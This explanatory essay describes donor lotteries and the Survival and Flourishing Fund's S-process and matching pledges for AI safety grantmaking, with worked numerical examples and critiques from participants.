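A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose holder recommends grants over time. In *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016), Shulman proposed that small donors pay into a larger donor's fund in return for a chance to direct a bigger sum from it. Small donors could in principle get the same chance by gambling or making very risky investments, but both would cost them more.

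Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered his own account for the first lottery. Under the original plan, each $1,000 would buy a 1% chance of directing $99,000 of a $100,000 pool, with the remaining $1,000 as a fee for the risk Christiano was taking. Eighteen people contributed $45,650, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. Christiano then cut the pool to that total, which removed the risk, and dropped the fee. The winner could still take a double-or-nothing bet to reach $100,000.

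Christiano and Shulman then asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to run the lottery, as Sam Deere explained in *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (2017). Christiano guaranteed a pool of $100,000. Giving What We Can later took over running it. The table adds the first draw to Giving What We Can's list of the 16 later draws, and gives results where announcements or winners' accounts include them.

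| Draw | Pools | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 | Tim Telleen-Lawton |
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave |
| January 2019 | $100,000; $500,000 | Guarantor won the smaller pool, Ross Rheingans-Yoo the larger |
| January 2020 | $100,000; $500,000 | Echo Nolan won the smaller pool, Elizabeth Barnes the larger |
| January 2021 | $20,000; $100,000; $500,000 | – |
| January 2022 | $100,000; $500,000; $2M | Two donors won $2.5M between them |
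| January 2023 | $100,000; $500,000; $2M | – |
| January 2024 | $100,000 | – |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | An anonymous donor |

*Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019) lists the 2020 winners, and *Donor lotteries*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, gives the 2022 result. The pools from 2018 onwards add up to $7.42 million, but Giving What We Can puts total winnings at $4.7 million, probably because the guarantor won the rest.

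The pools shrank after 2023 because the guarantor behind the larger ones withdrew. Giving What We Can would not say why, but said the reasons were unrelated to the lottery itself. It looked for new guarantors and reached $200,000 for the last draw, for which it reported contributions of $108,577.65 from 21 donors. One of them won, so the guarantor had to supply the remaining $91,400 or so.

Giving What We Can announced in April 2025 that it was ending the lottery. It said in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that it wanted to concentrate on persuading people to pledge part of their income, and that it was talking to EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about taking the lottery over. In December 2025, someone asked under its last announcement whether there would be another lottery, and was told that donors could organise one themselves, as they had in 2016. No successor appears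 to have opened since.

### What the winners did with the money

Telleen-Lawton had put in $5,050. He wrote in *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) that he would have spent a couple of hours choosing between organisations he already knew if he were giving away only that amount. Because he had about $46,000 to give, he looked for projects that would do something different because of his money.

In 2017 he gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, the largest donation it had received and enough to pay for the equivalent of one full-time employee. The grant's main effect was probably to speed up the group's work, since he estimated that it would otherwise have needed at least eight more months to start employing people. He believed that during the time it gained, the group found it easier to win larger grants and expand its projects, which included helping to organise a summer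 school on AI alignment.

In 2020, Telleen-Lawton made the second grant, giving the remaining $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, a new project that advised decision-makers on the pandemic. The team was deciding how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and he thought established funders might take much longer to commit.

Telleen-Lawton reported that he took more than three years to give the money away, partly because he was no longer satisfied with well-known charities that larger funders already supported. He estimated that investing the money better in the meantime would have earned at least another $5,000. He considered it a bigger mistake not to have told more people that he was looking for projects. Neither recipient had known about the money until he or a friend found them.

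Gleave, who later co-founded FAR.AI, won $100,000 in the second lottery. He spent about 45 hours on the decision, according to *Should donor lottery winners write reports?*. At $110 an hour, that time would be worth about $5,000. An entrant with a 10% chance of winning would expect to spend only 4.5 hours.

Gleave's *2017 donor lottery report* (2018) describes how he chose which organisations to fund. He wrote it mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations still needed a lot more money. One of them was ALLFED, a young organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Gleave also listed the measures he would use to judge his grants. The report won a prize from the EA Forum for its reasoning, as it was too early to know what the grants had achieved.

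Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won $500,000 in January 2019 and expected to spend it on the long-term future, which includes AI safety, or on building the effective altruism community. Rheingans-Yoo's *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020) reports that the first grants instead went to branches of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The European branch received $120,000 and the Asia-Pacific branch $45,000. Rheingans-Yoo had found that work on the long-term future already had large donors who knew it well, and that community organisations were hard to judge from Hong Kong. A second set of grants went to neglected responses to the pandemic. Almost two years after the draw, work on a third set had barely begun.

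The same report suggests how a winner can avoid repeating other funders' evaluations. Suppose ten separate features determine how good an organisation is, and the main funders have examined five and guessed at the rest. A donor who studies only the tenth, and finds it better than the funders assumed, can conclude that the organisation should get more money than it does. Rheingans-Yoo thought this works only if donors give a small share of the money, perhaps 20%, this way, because someone still has to evaluate the whole organisation. The donor also has to know what the other funders assumed, which is difficult when they do not publish their reasons.

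These accounts show that winners can find projects that larger funders missed, but they come from winners who chose to write about their grants. They are also weak evidence about AI safety, because Rheingans-Yoo turned to other causes after only a preliminary review of funding for the long-term future.

### Objections to lotteries

A lottery winner is not accountable to the other entrants. Under the rules, Giving What We Can publishes the winner's grants and encourages a written explanation but does not require one, and the winner can remain anonymous. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* describes its author's fear that expecting reports as thorough as Gleave's would put people off entering. The author changed their mind after a rough model estimated the benefits of reports at about 300 times the costs, mostly through better decisions by other donors. Then a reader pointed out that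 people tend to trust anyone who gives away a large sum, although a lottery winner may have no more experience than any other small donor. The author ended up unsure whether reports help.

Another commenter argued that reports push winners towards grants that are easy to defend in public and away from new, small or risky projects that only a few people know about. They guessed that a winner could do two to ten times as much good with projects that traditional funders would not support. At ten times, a winner who funds such projects does more good than with conventional grants even if almost 90% of the money achieves nothing, while at two times, at least half the money has to succeed. Someone who replied doubted that the typical entrant has the contacts to hear about such projects. Telleen-Lawton thought that living among effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area had helped him find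 them.

Some winners may not do the extra research. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Jeff Kaufman (2022) recalled that when he was donating enough each year to justify careful research, he did not do much, and what he did never changed his mind. With a winner like this, the $1,500 gain in the example disappears, though the money still does as much good as a direct gift. Giving What We Can advised people to enter only if they, or someone they trusted, would probably spend more time on the decision after winning.

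Kaufman also argued that a small donor who researches a decision and shares the results can influence other donors without winning a lottery. This is true of a donor whom others already listen to, but charities and experts will usually give more time to a donor with $100,000 to give, so a winner can often learn things that a small donor cannot. Kaufman added that far more people were working full-time on donation decisions than in 2016. In AI safety, the growth in funding has since made grantmakers scarce again.

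Donors who enter every year and never win may lose the habit of thinking about where to give. Giving What We Can saw a good case for continuing to give part of one's donations directly. An entrant in the first lottery split that year's $10,000 donation budget between the lottery and direct gifts, according to *My donations for 2016* (2016).

Losing is also the usual result. A donor who enters ten lotteries with a 10% chance each time has a 35% chance of never winning. The risk of losing matters little to a donor who cares only about the good the money does, if the pool is small compared with the field. The $200,000 pool of January 2025 was about 0.04% of what AI safety funders gave that year. The risk matters more to a charity with a budget of $50,000, which would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10% chance of $100,000. Supporters of a small cause can avoid the problem by holding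 a lottery among themselves, so the money stays within the cause whoever wins.

A comment on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* (2020) suggests that one winner might choose worse than many donors deciding separately. Some of those donors will know about a promising person or project that no fund has heard of, and they would do better to support it directly. A lottery winner may be unable to fund it, since the pool can usually go only to registered charities.

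### Compared with a managed fund

Giving What We Can often recommends funds run by experts, and suggests the lottery to donors who cannot find an expert whose judgement covers everything they care about. The choice depends on how much better the donor could do than the fund. In the earlier example, researching a $100,000 gift costs $5,000, or 5% of the pool. If a fund's choices are 30% better than the donor's unresearched choice, the donor's research has to find something more than 35% better than that unresearched choice for the lottery to be worth entering.

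A fund's managers see many applications side by side and can ask other funders about an applicant in confidence. A lottery winner starts without any applications to compare, though Giving What We Can offered to put winners in touch with experienced grantmakers. Telleen-Lawton, who did little to advertise, found two projects in three years. But a winner who has already found a good project can commit the money in days without persuading a committee.

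A winner can also give the whole pool to a fund. Rheingans-Yoo considered this but found the funds' recent grants as hard to assess as the organisations. For someone unsure which fund to trust, winning at least justifies the time needed to compare them. Donors who already know which fund they would choose gain nothing by entering a lottery first, and the fund has to wait for its money.

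## How the S-process turns several judgements into one set of grants

In the S-process, several people each direct part of the same budget on their own judgement, and a program combines their choices into one set of grants. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for simulation, because participants rerun the calculation throughout a round to see where the money would go if they changed their minds. According to Lightcone Commons, over $100 million has been given with this technology through SFF and a related programme called Lightspeed Grants.

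### A round from start to finish

Mowshowitz first served as a recommender in late 2021 and published a detailed account of that round. After a fourth round in 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that the core process had stayed the same apart from a new preliminary evaluation of applications.

A round starts with choosing the recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn picked candidates who seemed suited to the job and asked who was willing. He then chose six of them partly at random, aiming for varied views and a mix of new and returning recommenders.

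The recommenders look through the applications and declare conflicts of interest, which the group votes on. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but cannot fund it or join the discussion, so the applicant has one fewer possible backer. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the 2021 application of Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs Lightcone Commons, and thought this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

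Each recommender then draws a marginal value function for every applicant they evaluate. In 2021, recommenders set three inputs: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and the curvature of the line between those points. By default the line is straight, so if the first dollar is worth v and the value reaches zero at M dollars, the next dollar after a grant of x dollars is worth v × (1 − x/M). For example, if the first dollar is worth 10 and the value reaches zero at $1 million, the next dollar after $500,000 is worth 5. Changing the curvature keeps the value high for longer or makes it fall sooner.

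The units are arbitrary, so a recommender who multiplied every value by ten would still rank the applicants in the same order. The 2021 list included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round. Recommenders could give money to "hold" if they thought saving it was better than funding the remaining applicants.

The values are supposed to reflect the funder's goals as well as the recommender's judgement. Tallinn publishes his priorities, and *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) divides them into efforts to restrict AI development and efforts to make it go well if it continues. Recommenders may support work outside these priorities. Mowshowitz found it hard to know how much weight to give Tallinn's views relative to his own.

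Over several meetings, the recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic they think is worth discussing. The software also shows where they disagree most. The curves become final at the end of the last meeting.

Meanwhile, the funders read the recommenders' notes and can watch recordings of the discussions. Each funder also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct more money. A funder might want someone with unusual expertise to direct the first $500,000 but see little reason to let them direct another $2 million. In 2021, the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least, excluding money put in "hold".

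The program then hands out the money in steps of $1,000. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender who ranks highest on the funder's curves at that point, and then to the applicant whom that recommender ranks highest. When the program reads each curve, it counts the money already allocated by any recommender, so a recommender does not keep paying for something a colleague has covered.

The funders can still adjust the results, and they can use what they learned from the process to make grants it did not recommend. SFF says a round takes six to eight months. In 2026, applications closed on April 22 and SFF planned to announce the main results in September.

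### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and trusts two recommenders, R1 and R2, equally. The recommenders take turns allocating $100,000 at a time, and R1 goes first. The table shows how much each recommender values each successive $100,000 for applicants A, B and C.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 on A | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| R1 on B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
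| R1 on C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 on A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 on B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| R2 on C | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The six turns go as follows.

| Turn | Recommender | Two best options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | A at 10, B at 6 | A |
| 2 | R2 | B at 8, C at 7 | B |
| 3 | R1 | A at 7.5, B at 4 | A |
| 4 | R2 | C at 7, B at 6 | C |
| 5 | R1 | A at 5, B at 4 | A |
| 6 | R2 | B at 6, C at 3.5 | B |

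A receives $300,000, B $200,000 and C $100,000. On turn 3, R1 values B at only 4, because R2 has already provided B's first $100,000.

The funder could instead average the two sets of curves and spend the money wherever the average is highest. The averages are 5, 3.75 and 2.5 for A's first three steps, 7, 5 and 3 for B's, and 3.5 and 1.75 for C's first two. The six highest figures are 7, 5, 5, 3.75, 3.5 and 3, so B receives $300,000, A $200,000 and C $100,000. The only difference is that A's third $100,000 goes to B. R1 values A's third step at 5 and R2 values it at 0, so its average is 2.5, which is less than the 3 for B's third step.

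### Why one enthusiast is enough

R2 sees no value in A, yet A receives more than any other applicant. If both recommenders had to approve every grant, only B would get anything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that SFF designed the system to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that everyone is excited to fund. The grants therefore do not represent the group's average opinion.

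This suits a field where experts disagree about what will work. An applicant doesn't have to persuade all six recommenders, which helps when only one of them understands a technical project well enough to assess it. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the S-process as an efficient way to use very good judges, and credits SFF and Lightspeed with funding most of the work its author considers really useful.

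However, an organisation can miss out when many recommenders like it moderately but none puts it near the top. In 2024 SFF added the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. SFF weights the average to give each recommender equal influence. Without weights, someone who scored applicants out of 100 would have ten times the effect of someone who scored them out of 10.

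If this simulated recommender took every third turn in the worked example, after R1 and R2, it would give B $100,000 on each of its two turns. A would then receive $200,000, B $300,000 and C $100,000, the same as under averaging. In practice it has directed a smaller share of the money. In 2024 it directed $1.69 million of the $19.01 million that SFF recommended, and in 2025, according to SFF, $3.58 million of $34.33 million, or about 10%.

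In 2024 The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and Columbia University's History Lab ($27,000) received their whole recommendation from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Each presumably had moderate support from several people. By contrast, individual recommenders accounted for all of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025. One likely reason is that an applicant with a strong backer soon receives so much that, on the average curve, another dollar is worth little.

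### The record from 2019 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. The table shows five of its rounds since then. Totals include speculation grants that exceeded the amount the round later recommended.

| Round | Funders | Recommenders | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
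| Late 2021 | Tallinn and others | 6 | – | $9.6M |
| Late 2023 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute | 6 | $9–21M | $21.29M |
| 2024 | Tallinn | 12 | $5–15M | $19.86M |
| 2025 | Tallinn | 12 | $10–20M | $34.92M |
| 2026 main round | Tallinn, Moskovitz | 12 planned | $14–28M | $63.64M |

Tallinn has provided most of the money. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, contributed to early rounds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, joined for the 2023 round and paid about $1.5 million towards four grants. Half of that went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation.

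The 2023 total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, which ran alongside the S-process with its own recommenders. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, and many of the same organisations were likely to apply to both. To avoid paying for the same work twice, Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF's recommenders treated them as money the applicants already had (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The S-process itself recommended only $9.16 million that year, near the bottom of the estimate.

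Each round since then has exceeded its estimate, which makes it hard for other funders to plan around SFF. In 2025, a funder who expected SFF to spend $20 million, the top of its estimated range, would have underestimated by almost $15 million and might have paid for work that SFF was about to cover.

In 2024 SFF also doubled the number of recommenders and divided them into three tracks. Six are on the Main Track. Three are on the Freedom Track, which is about avoiding concentrations of authority and using AI to strengthen people's freedom, and three are on the Fairness Track, which is about using AI to empower the disempowered. Applicants can ask to be considered for either specialist track, but recommenders on any track can evaluate any eligible application.

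The estimates for each track have been even less reliable than those for whole rounds. In 2025 SFF expected the Freedom and Fairness recommenders to direct $2–4 million each, but the Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the Fairness recommenders $1.8 million. The Main Track, with twice as many recommenders as either, directed $14.97 million. The funder's curves determine how much each recommender directs, so a track's planned budget is a guess at what Tallinn will think of its recommenders' choices. The tracks also overlapped. Applicants who had asked for the Freedom Track received $11.82 million in all, so at least $2 million of the money the Freedom recommenders directed went to other applicants.

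In 2026 SFF added three separate rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with different recommenders and an estimated $2–4 million each. They are partly meant for projects that might not have found support in earlier rounds.

### How Tallinn and Moskovitz shared the 2026 round

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opened its 2026 round, it named Tallinn as its only funder. Moskovitz's $29.03 million accounts for much of the gap between the estimate and the result. Tallinn's $34.10 million alone would have exceeded the top of the estimate.

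The funders split the cost differently from grant to grant. Tallinn alone paid for 45 of the 115 grants on SFF's list, and Moskovitz's share of the other 70 ranged from under 1% to 98%. If they had split every grant in proportion to their total giving, Moskovitz would have paid 46% of each.

| Organisation | Tallinn, including matching pledges | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $2,201,000 | $0 |
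| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | $0 |
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | $243,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | $1,360,000 |
| SecureBio | $31,000 | $896,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $671,000 | $3,011,000 |

The most likely explanation is that each funder drew his own curves for the recommenders. If Tallinn gave more weight to one recommender and Moskovitz to another, each would mostly pay for the grants his preferred recommender favoured. The funders' final adjustments could also explain some of the differences. Moskovitz does not pay for any grant alone, probably because nearly every applicant had already received a speculation grant from Tallinn's money. Many of Tallinn's smallest contributions, such as the $31,000 for SecureBio, may be these speculation grants.

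Through SFF, Moskovitz funded work that his main grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, had reportedly avoided. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* describes him as unwilling to let Open Philanthropy fund some areas, including community building among rationalists, a movement interested in better reasoning and AI risk. The largest sum he gave through SFF in 2026 went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the movement's main website.

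### Larger requests and larger grants

In 2021 Mowshowitz advised applicants to ask for a lot of money if they wanted the largest possible grant. He meant this as a criticism of the process and would have preferred that applicants not need the advice. The problem came partly from anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one hears, and partly from the default straight line.

Suppose a charity can use $200,000 well and no more. A recommender values its first dollar at 10 and sets the limit at $200,000. If the recommender's money runs out when other applicants' next dollars are worth 5, the charity gets $100,000, because its curve reaches 5 halfway to the limit. If the charity persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, perhaps by saying it would not have to raise money next year, the curve reaches 5 at $200,000 and the grant doubles.

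A recommender could correct for this with the curvature setting. Mowshowitz thought using it to hit an exact amount was a hack, and rather dishonest for anyone who took the inputs seriously. An organisation's needs also tend to come in stages. It may have an excellent use for its first $200,000 but a much weaker use for the next $300,000, and a single smooth curve cannot show that drop. SFF was already planning an update that would let recommenders enter any falling curve.

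More flexible curves do not help a recommender who misunderstands them. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender from the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves originally gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. The colleague raised some of the limits after the author objected. Someone who thought they might be that colleague replied that the choice had made more sense in context, but agreed with the criticism as a whole.

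Inflated requests can also harm the organisations that make them. A group that has claimed it can use the money comes under pressure to spend it, since unspent money makes the next request harder to justify. In 2021 the recommenders told a few grantees that they did not have to spend their grants soon. Mowshowitz did not know whether this would work, because the grantees might still expect other donors to reward growth.

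### Little time for each application

Mowshowitz was also troubled that some applicants in 2021 received hundreds of thousands of dollars or more after remarkably little research. Usually only one person investigated an application in any depth, and not for many hours. The recommenders relied on impressions they already had and on people they knew, which gave an advantage to organisations with friends in effective altruism. Most of the money that year went to groups with an explicit connection to that movement, although SFF is not part of it.

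His notes on individual applicants show how this worked. He lost his notes on one group, PrivateARPA, and worried afterwards that he had relied too much on other people's impressions and wrongly left it unfunded. He originally thought Ought, a non-profit building AI research assistants, was doing harm. After other recommenders defended it, he concluded that it was probably worth funding and stopped opposing it. He was still confused about its work but did not investigate further, because he knew he would not be the one to fund it.

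Mowshowitz suggested hiring people to research every applicant before the recommenders began, and to check facts and answer questions during the round. By 2026 SFF had better software, including AI tools, which he said helped a lot. But the number of proposals had risen from about 120 the year before to about 200, and he found it impossible to keep so many in mind at once. He also thought the procedures wasted time by sending recommenders back to every application more than once.

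*SFF is very suboptimal* is harsher. Its author doubted that they had read a single application in full, because the forms were so long, and reported that recommenders often used AI summaries. The software lost some of their notes. The author still found the basic idea attractive, and guessed that SFF's grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

Staff at Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and could divide up the work in the app. They had found four damaged notes and could restore them. They also warned that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take attention away from the serious ones. Even with only 50 applications to judge, a recommender who kept to the suggested 30 hours would have 36 minutes for each, minus any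 time spent in meetings.

The same critic thought recommenders paid too little attention to funging, partly because the software does not make it easy to see. According to the critic, Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible funders to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it can't fund. But most recommenders are new to the job and do not know what professional grantmakers know about each group's prospects.

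### Strategic inputs

A recommender can sometimes direct more money to their own favourites by pretending to care less about an applicant that a colleague also likes. The same incentive leads separate funders to wait for each other to support an applicant they both like, but here it operates within a single round.

In the worked example, R1 and R2 both value B, but R2 pays for all of it. If R2 instead enters a false curve for B that starts at 3 and falls by 0.75 a step, R2 spends its first two turns on C. By R1's third turn, B has received nothing, so R1 values it at 6, more than A's 5, and pays for its first $100,000. R2 pays for the second $100,000. All three applicants end up with $200,000 each.

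| What the recommenders enter | A, B and C receive | Value to R1 | Value to R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $300,000, $200,000, $100,000 | 32.5 | 21 |
| R2 understates B | $200,000, $200,000, $200,000 | 27.5 | 24.5 |
| R2 understates B and R1 enters zero for B | $300,000, $100,000, $200,000 | 28.5 | 18.5 |

The last two columns use each person's honest curves. R2 gains 3.5 points by understating B, and R1 loses 5. If R1 suspects this and enters zero for B, R1 recovers one point, but both do worse than if both had been honest.

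Recommenders in a real round have plenty of chances to do this, because they can see the likely result before their curves become final. Mowshowitz was most tempted when someone else was about to fund a project he considered harmful, but he decided to follow the spirit of the process and thought everyone else did too. Besides honesty, recommenders had a practical reason to do so. The funder sets each person's budget at the end, and can cut it for someone who is obviously manipulating the numbers and may not invite them back. In 2026 Mowshowitz still thought SFF was unusually good at keeping people from gaming the system.

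Some distortions are unintentional. If recommenders really believed that the best applicants did hundreds of times as much good per dollar as the weakest, their numbers should have differed by that much, but in 2021 nobody's did. The recommenders were mostly ranking the applicants, so comparing one person's 8 with another's 6 meant little. This doesn't affect the turn-taking, where each recommender's money is allocated by their own ranking, but the Synthetic Mean Recommender depends on comparing numbers across recommenders, and equal weights only roughly solve that problem.

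### The unilateralist's curse

If several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether something happens. The group is therefore more likely to take a mistaken action than any one member would be, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each recommender has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding a harmful project excellent. The chance that at least one does so is 47% with six recommenders and 72% with twelve.

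The same arithmetic applies to good projects that are hard to recognise. If each recommender has only a 10% chance of seeing a project's value, it is far more likely that at least one of twelve will see it than that a single recommender will. Whether one enthusiast should be enough to get a project funded therefore depends on whether harmful projects or overlooked good ones are the bigger problem.

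Mowshowitz thought people were generally too reluctant to let others act, but believed the S-process went too far the other way. The calculation treated "this isn't very good" and "this is dangerous" alike. In the worked example, R2's zero for A could mean either, and A would receive $300,000 in both cases. Averaging curves that cannot go below zero has the same limitation.

The recommenders guarded against grants they thought harmful mainly by persuading each other. In 2021 several organisations had a potential backer until other recommenders argued that the organisations were harmful, and many of them received nothing. The recommenders could also issue an ultimatum in an extreme case. Mowshowitz believed they would have done so if one particular organisation had been about to get money, but he did not know whether it would have worked.

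At first, each recommender could also keep a grant off the public list, although the applicant would still receive the money. Mowshowitz pointed out that recommenders who didn't object would seem to endorse every listed grant, and he would have felt obliged to use this power against one organisation. The group voted unanimously to give up the power, so that SFF could publish the grants without implying that every recommender agreed with them.

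SFF later began recording disagreement openly. In its announcements for 2023 and 2024, each asterisk beside a grant represents one recommender who wished to disown it publicly. No grant had an asterisk in 2023. In 2024, the $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, had two. Donors can see this warning in the list, but it does not reduce the grant.

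Mowshowitz proposed two larger changes. The first was to let recommenders enter negative values, visible to everyone, and let each colleague decide how much weight to give them. The second was to fund the applicants that most recommenders would support on their own before anyone took turns. Nobody would have to use up their budget on a shared favourite, or pretend not to like it in the hope that someone else would pay. The Synthetic Mean Recommender partly does this, since it can fund applicants with broad support, but it has only about a tenth of the money and takes its turns alongside everyone else.

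### When good applicants outnumber the money

In 2021 Mowshowitz thought SFF had too much money for the applications it received. Any one recommender in control of the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it, and the group came close to spending it all only by combining everyone's choices. An applicant mainly had to convince one person that funding it was better than nothing.

By the next time he took part, the situation had reversed. Mowshowitz (2025) recalled in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there were plenty of worthy causes in 2024 and even more strong applications in 2025, many from organisations that were outgrowing what SFF could give them. In 2026 he would have been happy for his choices to receive vastly more money than the round had available, though the round turned out to be SFF's largest yet.

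Careful ranking matters much more in these conditions. In the worked example, $1 million would pay for everything either recommender values: $400,000 for A, $400,000 for B and $200,000 for C. The order of the turns would make no difference. With $300,000, R1 gives $200,000 to A, R2 gives $100,000 to B, and C gets nothing, although R2 values C's first $100,000 almost as highly as B's. If R2 had slightly overrated B after a hurried reading, that mistake alone would have left C without a grant.

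## Matching pledges as a signal between funders

Since 2025, some of the money from SFF's main rounds has depended on other donors giving too. The funder makes a matching pledge, a promise to give an organisation a set amount for each dollar it raises from others, up to a limit.

The earlier game between funders A and B shows how a matching pledge can help. Suppose A pledges to match up to $500,000 of outside money for Project X. If B gives X $500,000 and both spend the rest on their own projects, each gets 14 points. If B gives everything to Project Z, X fails, A spends its money on Project Y, and B gets 8 points. B can no longer get 16 points by leaving A to pay for X, unless B expects A to fund X anyway after the pledge lapses. One funder still has to give first. If B also offers only to match, neither pledge pays out, because SFF counts only money that the organisation has received.

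According to *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses its matching programme to attract more funders to the causes it has traditionally supported and to make its grantees less dependent on it. SFF also wants to be predictable to other donors, encourage those who might give more, and defer to them to some extent on how much an organisation should get.

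### What the applicant chooses

Matching is optional. An applicant who wants a pledge chooses:

- the matching rate, from 0.25x ($0.25 from SFF's funder for each $1 raised) to 4x ($4 for each $1)
- a baseline amount to receive as an ordinary grant before any money becomes a pledge
- a target for outside donations
- a deadline, between December 31 and the following September 30
- any donors whose gifts should not count, such as a large regular supporter

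The largest possible pledge is the target multiplied by the rate. In SFF's example, an imaginary Beta Institute asks for a baseline grant of $35,000 and a 2x match on $50,000 of donations, so its pledge can be at most $100,000. The first $35,000 that SFF recommends is an ordinary grant, the next $100,000 is a pledge, and anything above $135,000 is an ordinary grant again.

| SFF recommends | Ordinary grant | Matching pledge | Donations needed to claim the pledge |
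|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If the institute already had a $20,000 speculation grant, a fast grant SFF makes before a round, SFF would deduct it from the ordinary grant first. A $100,000 recommendation would then leave an ordinary grant of $15,000 and the same $65,000 pledge.

After each quarter, the organisation sends SFF copies of its donation receipts, which SFF checks. An organisation that misses its target still receives matching money for what it raised, but each quarterly payment must be at least $10,000. At a 0.25x matching rate, the organisation must raise at least $40,000 in a quarter to receive a payment. The pledges are not legally binding.

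### How a pledge raises an applicant's score

SFF's program favours applicants who ask for part of their money as a pledge. It does this in six steps, although SFF warns that the details may change:

1. It runs the round without any matching, to find how much each applicant would receive.
2. It works out how much that money is worth on the recommenders' marginal value functions.
3. It works out the expected value again, this time including the outside donations it attributes to the pledge.
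4. It divides the result of step 3 by the result of step 2. SFF calls this the leverage multiplier, and it is 1 for applicants without a pledge.
5. It multiplies each recommender's curve for the applicant by the multiplier.
6. It runs the round again with the new curves, which gives the final amounts.

Suppose the first dollar to a charity is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to 0 at $400,000. Over the first $100,000 the value falls from 10 to 7.5, so the average is 8.75. If we count in units of $100,000, the first $100,000 is worth 8.75 and the first $200,000 is worth 15.

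If the charity would receive $100,000 in step 1, asks for all of it as a 1x pledge and is sure to raise the matching $100,000, it will have $200,000. That is worth 15, compared with 8.75 for an ordinary grant of $100,000, so the multiplier is 15 ÷ 8.75, or about 1.71. If SFF expects the charity to claim only half of the pledge, the charity will have $50,000 from SFF and $50,000 from others. That is worth the same 8.75 as the ordinary grant, so the multiplier is 1 and the charity gains nothing in the ranking.

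The amount SFF recommends can rise by more than the multiplier. In step 1, the charity's recommended grant stopped at $100,000 because other applicants' next dollars were also worth 7.5. With a multiplier of 1.71, the charity's first dollar counts as 17.1, and the value of each further dollar falls to 7.5 only at $225,000. The charity asked for a match on only $100,000 of donations, so the other $125,000 would be an ordinary grant with no conditions. The real gain would be smaller, because the extra money has to come from other applicants and the cut-off would rise, but applicants still have a strong reason to opt in.

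### Donations that would have come anyway

The calculation treats the outside money as a result of the pledge. Under SFF's rules, however, a donation counts if it arrives between the announcement and the deadline, even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or has never heard of the pledge. SFF's outline of the calculation includes an adjustment for pledges that applicants will not fully claim, but none for donations that would have come anyway.

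Suppose half of the charity's $100,000 in donations would have come anyway. The pledge then caused only $50,000 of them, so the total in step 3 becomes $150,000. This is worth 12.19, which lowers the multiplier from 1.71 to 1.39. A stricter calculation, which starts both figures from the $50,000 the charity would have had anyway, gives 1.38. With a multiplier of 1.39, the recommendation in the example would be about $185,000 instead of $225,000.

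*My 2025 donations so far* (2025), a list by a donor who had sold some OpenAI shares, includes $100,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure. SFF matched the gift, but the donor had not known it would, so the gift could not have depended on the pledge.

### What field experiments have found

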